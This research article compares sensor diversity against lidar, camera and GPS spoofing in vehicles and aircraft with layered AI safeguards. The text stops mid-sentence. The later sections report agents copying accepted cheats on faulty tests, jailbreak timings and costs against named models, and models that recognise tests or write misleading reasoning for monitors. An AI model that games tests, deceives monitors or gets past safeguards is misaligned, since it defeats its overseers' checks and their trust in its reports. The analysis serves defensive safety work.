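| | Lidar spoofer | Camera and lidar spoofers together | Passive object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laser transmitter with automatic aiming | Infrared projector and lidar spoofer | Shaped, printed or reflective object |
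| Reported price | $2,300 in parts, plus $11,400 for laboratory instruments and a laptop | None, since the researchers built no hardware | None in the surveys |
| Knowledge | Little for simple flooding, some for lidars with fingerprinting | Alignment of the car's camera and lidar | Usually full knowledge of the software while designing the object |
| Position | Roadside, with a clear view of the lidar from up to 110 metres | Clear view of both sensors, from roughly 10 to 100 metres | On another vehicle, or in or near the car's path |
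| Timing during the attack | Continuous aiming for several seconds | Continuous aiming, with both signals 10 to 50 milliseconds apart at most | None if the object stays in place |
| Repeatability | Reusable, but has to track each car | Reusable, but has to track each car with two devices | May affect every passing car with the same software |
| Exposure to discovery | Device at the roadside during the attack, with a beam people can't see | Two devices present during the attack | Object may remain as evidence after the attacker has left |

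Laboratory instruments made up most of the spoofer's price. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimate that someone with the necessary engineering skill could replace the most expensive one, which cost $6,700, with a device costing $400 or less. That would reduce the total from $13,700 to about $7,400, so the price alone is a poor measure of the effort.

A passive object such as Cao and colleagues' altered cone needs no coordination on the road, because the attacker does the difficult work while designing it. The advantage is smaller when the object has to move, as in Zhu and colleagues' drone experiment, because someone has to keep two objects in position in front of the victim.

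Khan and colleagues consider attacks with physical objects more accessible and easier to scale than interference with sensors, and they classify most published attacks on fusion as physical-object attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that fusion attacks are rare because they require synchronisation. Synchronisation hardly matters to an attacker who uses a well-designed object such as a cone, although it is a real obstacle to one who uses two transmitters.

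Zhang and colleagues point out that a passive object optimised under ideal conditions may not suit conditions on the road. The object also works only where someone has placed it, and the attacker cannot easily switch it off when the wrong car approaches. An attacker targeting one particular vehicle might therefore prefer a transmitter, but the object's indiscriminate effect is an advantage to an attacker who doesn't mind which car crashes.

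### A missing comparison

None of the studies described here compared the time or money needed to achieve the same goal on the same vehicle with one sensor and with several. Hallyburton and colleagues came closest when they ran one lidar attack with and without camera data, but they compared success rates rather than effort. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues published detailed prices for attacking one kind of sensor.

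Combining prices from different studies gives only a crude estimate of the cost of attacking lidar and camera together. Xiao and colleagues report that some lasers capable of blinding optical sensors cost less than $100, work from more than 10 metres away and need no knowledge of the sensor. Adding one to blind the camera would raise the price of the lidar spoofer, which uses $2,300 in parts, by less than 5 per cent. But the car could detect that its camera had been blinded and slow down. The attacker would also have to aim a second device, and keeping a laser on a distant camera tends to require a fixed mount. To make the camera register a false pedestrian instead, the attacker would need the infrared projector, for which Khan and Hasan give no price.

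A proper comparison would fix the attackers' goal, such as making a particular car fail to stop for a particular obstacle in at least half of all approaches. Several teams with the same initial knowledge would attack the car while its software used the camera, the lidar, both, or both with radar. The researchers would record each team's hours, spending and failed attempts before it reached the goal, and again when it repeated the attack on another car of the same model. The comparison would need several teams because one lucky or unusually skilled team could make any sensor appear easy to deceive. The teams would also have to be free to use passive objects, since a test limited to transmitters would probably overstate how much protection the second sensor adds.

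## What attacks on vehicles and aircraft in service show

Incidents in ordinary service show how people have disrupted vehicles and aircraft so far, though they can't replace a controlled comparison of attack costs. Military units have disrupted many aircraft instruments at once by interfering with a single satellite signal, usually while targeting something else. People who wanted to stop robotaxis have done so without deceiving any sensor.

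### Interference with satellite positioning

Airliners lose their satellite position, or receive a false one, far more often than they did a few years ago. The EU aviation safety agency's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (EASA, 2026) describes jamming and spoofing as increasingly intense and sophisticated, particularly around the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft in and around Dutch airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

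Most of the global figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) cites IATA's estimate of 59 signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, reports of jamming were 67 per cent more frequent than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193 per cent more frequent.

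Estimates of how often GPS interference occurs depend heavily on the counting method. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, but in 2022 recorded flight data already showed signal losses at about 40 times that rate. Many of those losses were probably too brief to report, and some may have had other causes. Still, reports may miss a good deal of interference.

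Few of those responsible for GPS spoofing seem to have been targeting airliners. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, attributes nearly all the spoofing to military units, which use it mainly to confuse drones. The group found no example of a direct, targeted attack on a civil aircraft. CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, likewise describes civil aircraft as affected but not directly targeted in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026).

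These incidents therefore show the accidental effects of one false signal. Someone targeting a particular airliner could introduce a less obvious position error than a sudden jump to another country, but would also have to track a fast-moving aircraft.

### An approach to Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, an Airbus A319 of the Romanian airline Dan Air was flying from London Luton to Bacău in eastern Romania. According to the airline's timeline in Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, satellite reception began to deteriorate at 23:32 UTC. At 23:45, controllers told the crew that radar showed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 kilometres) from the position displayed in the cockpit. The instruments were still displaying data that seemed valid.

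BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, which relays preliminary information from the Romanian authorities, reports repeated fault messages for both GPS receivers. The navigation system nevertheless indicated high accuracy while the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the radio beam marking the runway's centreline. At 23:55 the crew received a terrain warning and broke off the approach. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers for headings and landed at 00:20.

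Dan Air's internal investigation blamed spoofing, but it also listed fatigue, a heavy workload, too much trust in GPS and confirmation bias as contributing factors. An airline has some interest in finding an outside cause, and Romania's accident investigators opened their own inquiry. The terrain warning may well have been genuine, because the aircraft was far off course.

An airliner has several instruments that could expose a false position, but many of them use the same satellite signal. A second GPS receiver is the least useful because the false transmission reaches both. Each receiver also checks its satellites against one another by leaving out one at a time and looking for a result that differs from the rest. This can detect one faulty satellite, but not a spoofer who imitates all of them, because the false signals agree with one another.

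The receiver then passes the position to the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its route. OPSGROUP explains that newer computers select whichever source appears most accurate, and a spoofed receiver can report high integrity. Some computers also use the false position to work out which ground beacons are within range, so they reject beacons that are actually nearby as too distant. Apollo's positioning software failed in a similar way when its outlier test rejected correct lidar positions.

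Many inertial navigation systems built since about 2010 are hybrids that use satellite positions to correct their own drift. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Summary of Jamming and spoofing events in recent times*, criticises such a system for accepting a satellite fix "without enough skepticism". If the fix is false, the inertial fallback repeats the error instead of revealing it.

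Terrain warning systems have the same weakness. The enhanced version checks for terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, explains that this function receives the raw satellite position without it passing through the navigation computer. A false position can therefore cause a warning over flat land or suppress one in front of a mountain. EASA reports that false "pull up" warnings have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with controllers. IFALPA also worries that pilots who have had several false warnings may ignore a real one.

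Spoofing can also disrupt an aircraft's clock, which is a less obvious route of attack. Satellites broadcast the time along with the data needed to calculate a position, and aircraft use that time to correct their clocks. A spoofed clock can jump to a different date. Messages between pilots and controllers carry a timestamp from that clock, and one of the two common message systems can reject messages that appear to come from the past or the future. The published accounts of the Bacău flight mention no clock trouble, but Boeing (2026) lists shifts in time and date among the effects it has observed, along with false positions and terrain warnings. NDTV's *How GPS Spoofers "Hack Time" On Commercial Airlines, Hit Flight Ops* quotes the security specialist Ken Munro on reports of aircraft clocks that "start to do weird things" during spoofing.

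The effects of spoofing can outlast the false signal. A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time. If a spoofer supplies false data with a future expiry time, the receiver may keep them after the aircraft leaves the area and use them when the real satellite rises above the horizon an hour or more later. OPSGROUP thinks this may explain why the recorded track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 was erratic for the whole journey after spoofing near the start.

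### Which sources stayed sound

At Bacău, the controllers' radar and the runway's radio beam, neither of which uses satellites, exposed the error. The controllers then used radar to guide the aircraft back, but they had told the crew of the discrepancy ten minutes before the terrain warning. An independent source helps only if the crew or the software acts on a disagreement between that source and the others.

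Older inertial systems that take no satellite input are unaffected by spoofing in flight, and OPSGROUP notes that hybrid systems also calculate a purely inertial position. That position drifts, but spoofing can't change it. The basic ground-proximity warning also keeps working, because it measures height with a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground. It gives less notice than the enhanced version because it doesn't check the terrain ahead.

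Some crews disconnect GPS in advance when they suspect it will be unreliable. OPSGROUP's *New GPS spoofing incident shows how it works* (2023) describes a business jet flying from southern Turkey towards Cyprus whose crew had disabled the GPS inputs before entering the affected area. When they briefly selected GPS again on one side, both GPS positions showed the aircraft over Beirut, about 120 nautical miles away. By disabling the inputs, the crew had manually separated GPS from the other systems, because the aircraft's design did not keep them separate. Many aircraft allow this only in part, and OPSGROUP regards the inability to isolate the receiver as a major problem.

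A modern emergency beacon transmits its position from satellite navigation, which may be false, but rescue satellites also calculate the beacon's location from the arrival time and frequency of its distress signal. In several cases during 2024, the transmitted position was false and rescuers could use the calculated one instead.

Adding more satellite systems is much less effective. OPSGROUP expects receivers that use several constellations or frequencies to be protected only very briefly, because the spoofer's operators can change a few settings to imitate the additional signals. They would have to divide their transmitter's power among more signals, which reduces its range. But they would need no new kind of access or skill, so adding a second satellite system against this attacker is more like adding a second camera than adding a lidar.

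Ground beacons can also give wrong readings. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee* concerns a flight from Paris to La Réunion in August 2026 that encountered satellite jamming over the Red Sea. Hours later, during the descent, the crew noticed errors in the distances measured from radio beacons, so they landed by sight. The BEA is still investigating, and the two problems may be unrelated.

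A fatal accident in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 shows how a backup can have hidden requirements. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes an air ambulance that lost GPS while the US military was jamming it nearby, as a published notice had warned. A controller gave the crew headings, and the crew asked to fly the airport's instrument landing system approach, which uses radio beams from the ground to guide aircraft. But pilots are not allowed to fly that approach without a local air-pressure reading, and the airport's automated weather station was out of service.

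The military paused the jamming at the controllers' request. The crew then reported that they could see their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. The military was told it could resume jamming. About five minutes later, on a moonless night, the aircraft hit a mountain between it and the airport, killing all four people on board. The NTSB has not determined the cause. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls jamming a "factor", which goes further than the preliminary report.

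The laboratory also says that some tests in the area involve spoofing, and that the army placed jammers around the perimeter to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civil aircraft. The army accepted the disruption caused by jamming to keep aircraft from being deceived, much as a car accepts disruption by stopping when its sensors disagree.

EASA now advises airlines to check, before flying into an affected area, that their backup systems do not rely on satellites. It also wants authorities to keep ground beacons and landing systems in operation. Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for IATA, also argues for keeping them until robust alternatives exist. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 with eight fatal accidents, so crews and controllers evidently coped with nearly all the interference. That record reflects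 the value of independent sources, but also of trained people who can compare them, and a driverless car has no crew to do this.

### Stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone

In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis operated by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against the companies' plans to expand, which state regulators were about to vote on.

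The cone was real, so the activists did not need to deceive any sensor, and additional sensors would not have stopped them. They relied on the software responding cautiously to the cone. A cone costs perhaps $20, less than a hundredth of the price of the parts in the lidar spoofer that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built. Using one also requires no knowledge of the car, though the person placing it has to walk up to a vehicle covered in cameras.

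People can also use a driverless car's caution against its passenger. In September 2024, a woman in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco filmed two men who blocked the car by standing in front of it and asked for her phone number. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed, but a developer can't easily let the software do the same, because a car that pushes past people who mean harm may also push past a pedestrian who has frozen in fear. Better remote assistance would shorten the delay without making the car less careful.

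These methods suit someone who wants to stop a car, but they can't replace an attack that makes a moving car fail to detect a pedestrian. It therefore remains unclear how much a second sensor deters someone who wants to cause a crash. Even that person has simpler options, such as dropping an object from a bridge.

### What a lack of known attacks would mean

Incidents involving cones and blocked roads do not show whether anyone has maliciously spoofed the camera, lidar or radar of a vehicle in public service. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that the sensors are secure.

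OPSGROUP found no targeted attack on a civil aircraft, but strong defences cannot have been the reason, because signals from existing transmitters were already reaching airliners and by August 2024 were affecting about 1,500 flights a day. The units operating the transmitters had other targets. If their aims changed, years without a targeted attack would offer little reassurance.

Attacks can also go unrecognised. Controllers warned the Dan Air crew, but the crew still took the false position for a real one. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined capability to detect all threats of this kind in real time. On the road, a false object that appears for a second may leave only a record of hard braking, which looks like an ordinary software error. Missing lidar points could be mistaken for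 the effect of dirt or spray. The company that holds the recordings may have no reason to search them for an attack, or to publish what it finds.

Suppose that investigators recognise and publish one sensor attack in 20. After 20 attacks, there would still be a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the public had heard of none. The one-in-20 rate is invented, but nobody can infer the number of attacks from the number of known cases without some estimate of the real rate.

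High cost may explain the lack of known attacks, and this explanation is the most favourable to sensor diversity. It would be more convincing if attackers regularly deceived camera-only cars but not cars that also have lidar and radar. If neither kind of car were attacked, the extra sensors could not explain it. More likely reasons would be that attackers lack a motive, that attacks go undetected, or that traffic cones are an easier way to disrupt a car.

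## What this means for layered AI safeguards

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, also use several imperfect defences at once, hoping that one layer will stop a harmful request that another lets through. As with a car's camera and lidar, this works only if the layers rarely fail together.

### The usual layers

The table lists the common safeguards around a deployed model. It draws mainly on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them.

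| Layer | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Attackers keep finding requests that still work |
| Input and output filters | Check each request before the model answers, and each answer before the user sees it | Some attacks get past them, and they need extra computing |
| Account checks | Verify who the user is and close accounts involved in crime | Attackers may borrow or buy someone else's account |
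| Monitoring | Looks for misuse in a user's conversations, or for harmful plans in the model's written reasoning | Some misuse is hard to recognise, and the reasoning can mislead |
| Human review | Lets a person approve or overrule what the system does | People are slow and tend to trust the AI too much |

The survey recommends combining these layers because each has gaps. Attacks succeed less often than they used to, but one project still collected more than 60,000 successful ones against leading models. The survey compares the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which substantially reduce infections in combination although none is fully effective. But vaccines and masks work in quite different ways, while AI safeguards may share weaknesses, and an attacker, unlike a virus, can deliberately search for gaps. The survey defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping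 layers", so a developer would have to demonstrate that the layers are independent.

Most of these layers work like a car that brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle. A harmful request has to get past all of them, but each layer also blocks some legitimate requests, and those errors add up. Human review is different if reviewers see only the conversations a filter has flagged, because they can correct the filter's false alarms but can't catch anything it missed.

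Several layers disappear together when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters and account checks, and can retrain the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple example to show why independence matters. Suppose a developer has ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, and any one of them is enough if it works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

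Even a weak correlation between failures removes most of the benefit. Under the beta-factor model that engineers use for hardware, if 1 per cent of each technique's failures were common to all ten, the chance of a joint failure would be about one in 1,000. This is ten million times higher than if the failures were independent.

To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing an AI system to be safe with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail:

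- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in its training, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
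- **Judging:** it is not much easier to judge an answer than to produce one.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that the technique is vulnerable to that condition:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (people rate the model's answers) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
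| AI feedback (another AI rates them by written rules) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate (two AIs argue before a human judge) | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering (developers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
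| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, which then learn from the result) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to adopt, and they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the standard training process that all three rely on. A developer who adds AI feedback to human feedback therefore gains no protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, and generalisation is the only condition to which both are clearly vulnerable. Cost would still be a problem, though, because a developer who combined them would have to pay for both.

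Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis exploratory. They filled in the table by reasoning from the literature, without measuring any failure rates. A "yes" means a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be large or small, and two techniques with the same failure mode need not fail on the same occasion. Their discussion is less favourable to some techniques than the table is. There they count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, for example, and describe iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception and collusion.

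The analysis also leaves out filters, monitoring and other controls around a finished model, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently. The analysis suggests a developer who used several training methods should probably count them as one layer.

### How often language models err together

When a developer uses a second language model to filter or review the output of a first, the two models may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, whose questions had more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

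Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different developers. Random choice is a rather low baseline for agreement, because any reader would find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

These figures also don't give the chance that two safeguards fail together. A filter only decides whether to block a request, so two filters that are both wrong necessarily agree. The important number is how often they are wrong about the same request. One way to express it is error consistency. Let o be the share of cases in which two systems are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

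error consistency = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose that two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of those requests. If testers find 91 per cent instead, the error consistency is 0.5, and 5.5 per cent of harmful requests get past both filters, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were independent.

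*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for whether models give different wrong answers and how confident each model is. The researchers applied it to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

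Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

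Buying a reviewer from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, just as using separate teams of programmers didn't. But both studies used exam-style questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither measured how often a filter misses the requests that get past a model's refusal training. That rate could be higher or lower than these results suggest, particularly when an attacker chooses the requests.

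Safeguards can also be more alike than their designers intended. Goel and colleagues cite unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two have much the same effect on the model.

### Failures that spread between agents

Errors can also become dependent while a system is running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

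Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent did, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Suppose an operator gives the same job to three such agents in the hope that at least one will follow the rules. If each cheated independently 7 per cent of the time, all three would cheat in about 0.03 per cent of cases. If the second and third agents see the first one's cheat accepted, the chance is roughly

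0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.06

or about 180 times as high. An operator who had tested the agents only one at a time would not have expected this.

Rejecting a cheat afterwards helped only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. It is unclear how much the rejected examples contributed, because in a separate experiment a third of agents cheated with nothing in the record, after reading that code which passed the tests would be accepted.

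Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When nobody objected, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This seems to be a strong reason to mix models, but the ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

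Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The agents may have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass, and not only because its acceptance seemed to permit cheating. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell from 70 to 39 per cent, so starting a new conversation may restore some separation.

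There are signs of similar behaviour outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the behaviour more than it caused it.

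### What it takes to get past the layers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, the experts looked for a universal attack, one that works for many different harmful requests, and tested it on biological misuse. They defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

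AISI attributes progress of this kind to added layers, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies finding and fixing weaknesses faster. But the two systems differed in more than their number of layers, so the factor of 40 doesn't measure the effect of any one layer. It is also based on expert attackers, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

Seven hours is still only a day's work, and AISI has found universal attacks on every system it has tested. Smartcard evaluators distinguish between working out an attack and repeating it. AISI's hours are for working out an attack, and repeating a universal one may take very little time until the developer fixes the weakness.

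Protection also varies between systems and subjects. Basic attacks defeated some recent systems, and even well-protected systems are usually weaker against misuse outside biology. A company may build a filter for only one kind of request, so the number of layers an attacker has to defeat can depend on the subject. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and a filter built on a weaker model may not be able to interpret everything the main model can.

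FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it costs to defeat a model's safeguards. The research organisation tested four leading models under identical conditions to see whether they could be made to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while defeating the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. Someone who wants such help and doesn't care which model provides it will choose the easiest one, just as a saboteur would look for an older car with fewer sensors.

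McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a layered system and tested attacks on it (*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, 2025). Ordinary attacks never succeeded on the most dangerous requests, but an attack designed for the layers succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Similarly, a simple lidar attack failed against most camera-lidar networks until Hallyburton and colleagues redesigned it to account for the camera.

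The 71 per cent figure may not apply to commercial systems, which probably use larger models and better-trained filters. But McKenzie and colleagues allowed their filters to block 15 per cent of legitimate requests, far more than a real service could tolerate. A service with a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly refuse 150,000 of them.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work, because seven hours of computing is much easier to obtain than seven hours of a scarce expert's time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal attacks on even the best-defended systems.

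### Car sensors and AI safeguards compared

| | Sensors on a car | Layers around a model |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Light, laser echoes and radio waves | Often the same text, or the model's reply to it |
| What they may share | The scene, a clock, a position estimate, later software | Training data, a base model, a developer, the text itself |
| Where the attacker has to be | Usually near the car | Anywhere with internet access |
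| Repeating an attack | Needs an object or a device at each place | Often needs only copied text |
| After a failed attempt | The attacker may be seen, and equipment may remain | The service refuses the request and may close the account |
| Repair | A software update may help, but new sensors take years | A company can change a model it hosts for all users at once, but can't recall published weights |
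| Cautious response | Slowing or stopping, which can be dangerous | Refusing, which is usually safe but frustrates legitimate users |

On most of these points, the layers around a model look weaker than a car's sensors. A printed pattern can mislead a camera without changing the lidar data, but an attacker's text reaches both the input filter and the model unchanged, and it also influences the answer that the output filter checks. An attacker typing at home also faces no equivalent of the practical barriers to sensor attacks, such as having to aim a laser at a moving car.

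Developers of hosted models have some advantages because they can record every request, including failed attempts, and quickly fix a weakness for all users. An attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next, so adding layers can still lengthen the attacker's search.

How much layers slow an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request. An attacker who knows this can keep what worked and change only the rest. In the earlier two-step example, an attacker who could keep a first success needed 20 tries on average instead of 100. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that all refusals look the same and take the same time. They also advise developers not to use publicly available models as filters, presumably because an attacker could practise on a copy. However, uniform refusals also keep legitimate users from learning what to change.

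The comparison with sensors is weaker still if the model itself is the adversary. Unlike a lidar, an AI model might come to pursue an aim that its developers would reject. It could then behave well in tests, write harmless-looking reasoning for the monitor and mislead the human reviewer. These three failures would have a single cause, even if they looked separate. They would tend to happen together when the model tried to deceive, just as the camera and the lidar tended to fail together in fog.

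This is partly a forecast, but models already show some of the necessary behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. It also warns that models can learn to write misleading reasoning if developers train them to make their reasoning look benign. A monitor that runs on a copy of the model it watches may share that model's aim, in which case adding more copies would provide little protection.

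### Whether weak layers add up

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. For example, government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found will get past ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs, however many there are. A defender with a limited budget might do better to build one very secure layer.

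How much extra layers help depends on how they fail. If each layer stops every attacker below a fixed level of capability and none above it, only the strongest layer matters. For example, if ten layers each stop the same 90 per cent of attackers, the remaining 10 per cent get past all ten. But if each layer has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping even the most capable attackers, five layers would stop 67 per cent of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

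Real layers probably fall somewhere between these cases. AISI's experts found a way past every system, which supports OscarD's point about very capable attackers. But the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours still matters for attackers with less skill or patience, who are presumably far more numerous.

OscarD also argues for layers because even one that is unlikely to stop an attack may delay it, reveal it or use up the attacker's resources. Suppose a harmful project needs 50 answers from a model, and monitoring has a 2 per cent chance of detecting each one. The chance of detecting at least one is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), provided the monitor doesn't miss them all for the same reason. An investigator might then stop the project before it does harm, though a warning afterwards wouldn't prevent the harm if a single answer were enough to cause it.

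Some layers also make others more effective. If a company closes an account after 20 blocked requests on average, an attacker who needs 100 tries will lose about five accounts. This hardly matters if a new account takes a minute to open, but it may be a serious obstacle if each one requires a different person's identity documents.

Delaying attackers can help society as well as an individual company. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can readily use it. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer even if they eventually fail, giving governments and companies more time to prepare.

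Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers use defence in depth because even an excellent barrier may fail, and don't treat it as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replies that budgets force a choice anyway. More layers also make a system harder to understand and give attackers more interactions to exploit. For an AI far more capable than people, OscarD would rather have one strong, easily checked safety argument than many vague ones, but concedes that strong arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed errors.

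Both sides seem right about different adversaries. Extra layers are worth having against people with limited skill, time or willingness to risk being caught. Another layer adds almost nothing against an adversary who can defeat every layer of that kind. The developer then needs a layer that the adversary's abilities don't help to defeat.

### Layers that resemble a different sensor

A second text filter from another developer is like a second camera of a different make. It may have different blind spots, but it depends on the same signal. Human reviewers judge differently, but they usually read the same text. A layer resembles a different kind of sensor when it relies on evidence that the attacker's text can't change.

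Account checks come fairly close to being an independent safeguard because they verify who is asking, and clever wording doesn't produce a valid identity document. They do little against a malicious user with a genuine account, or against a model that misbehaves without prompting from a user.

Controls on physical materials are further removed from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack and screening of synthetic DNA orders. A supplier can screen an order without knowing what the customer asked a chatbot, so the check works even if the customer used an unprotected open-weight model. But these controls protect only against harms that require those materials, which excludes cyberattacks.

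Restricting what AI agents can reach may be the best equivalent of adding a different kind of sensor. A program that blocks internet access does not have to judge whether an agent's intentions are good. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded after agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing. However, such restrictions make an agent less useful, and an agent good at finding software flaws might find one in the barrier itself.

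Monitors of a model's internal activity are an intermediate case. They measure something other than text, but an attacker's text can still influence it. Vaid trained a simple detector on one open model to recognise the internal signs of having permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlapped, so the signal may be real but is not yet reliable enough to use as an alarm.

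### What to measure before multiplying

For any two layers A and B,

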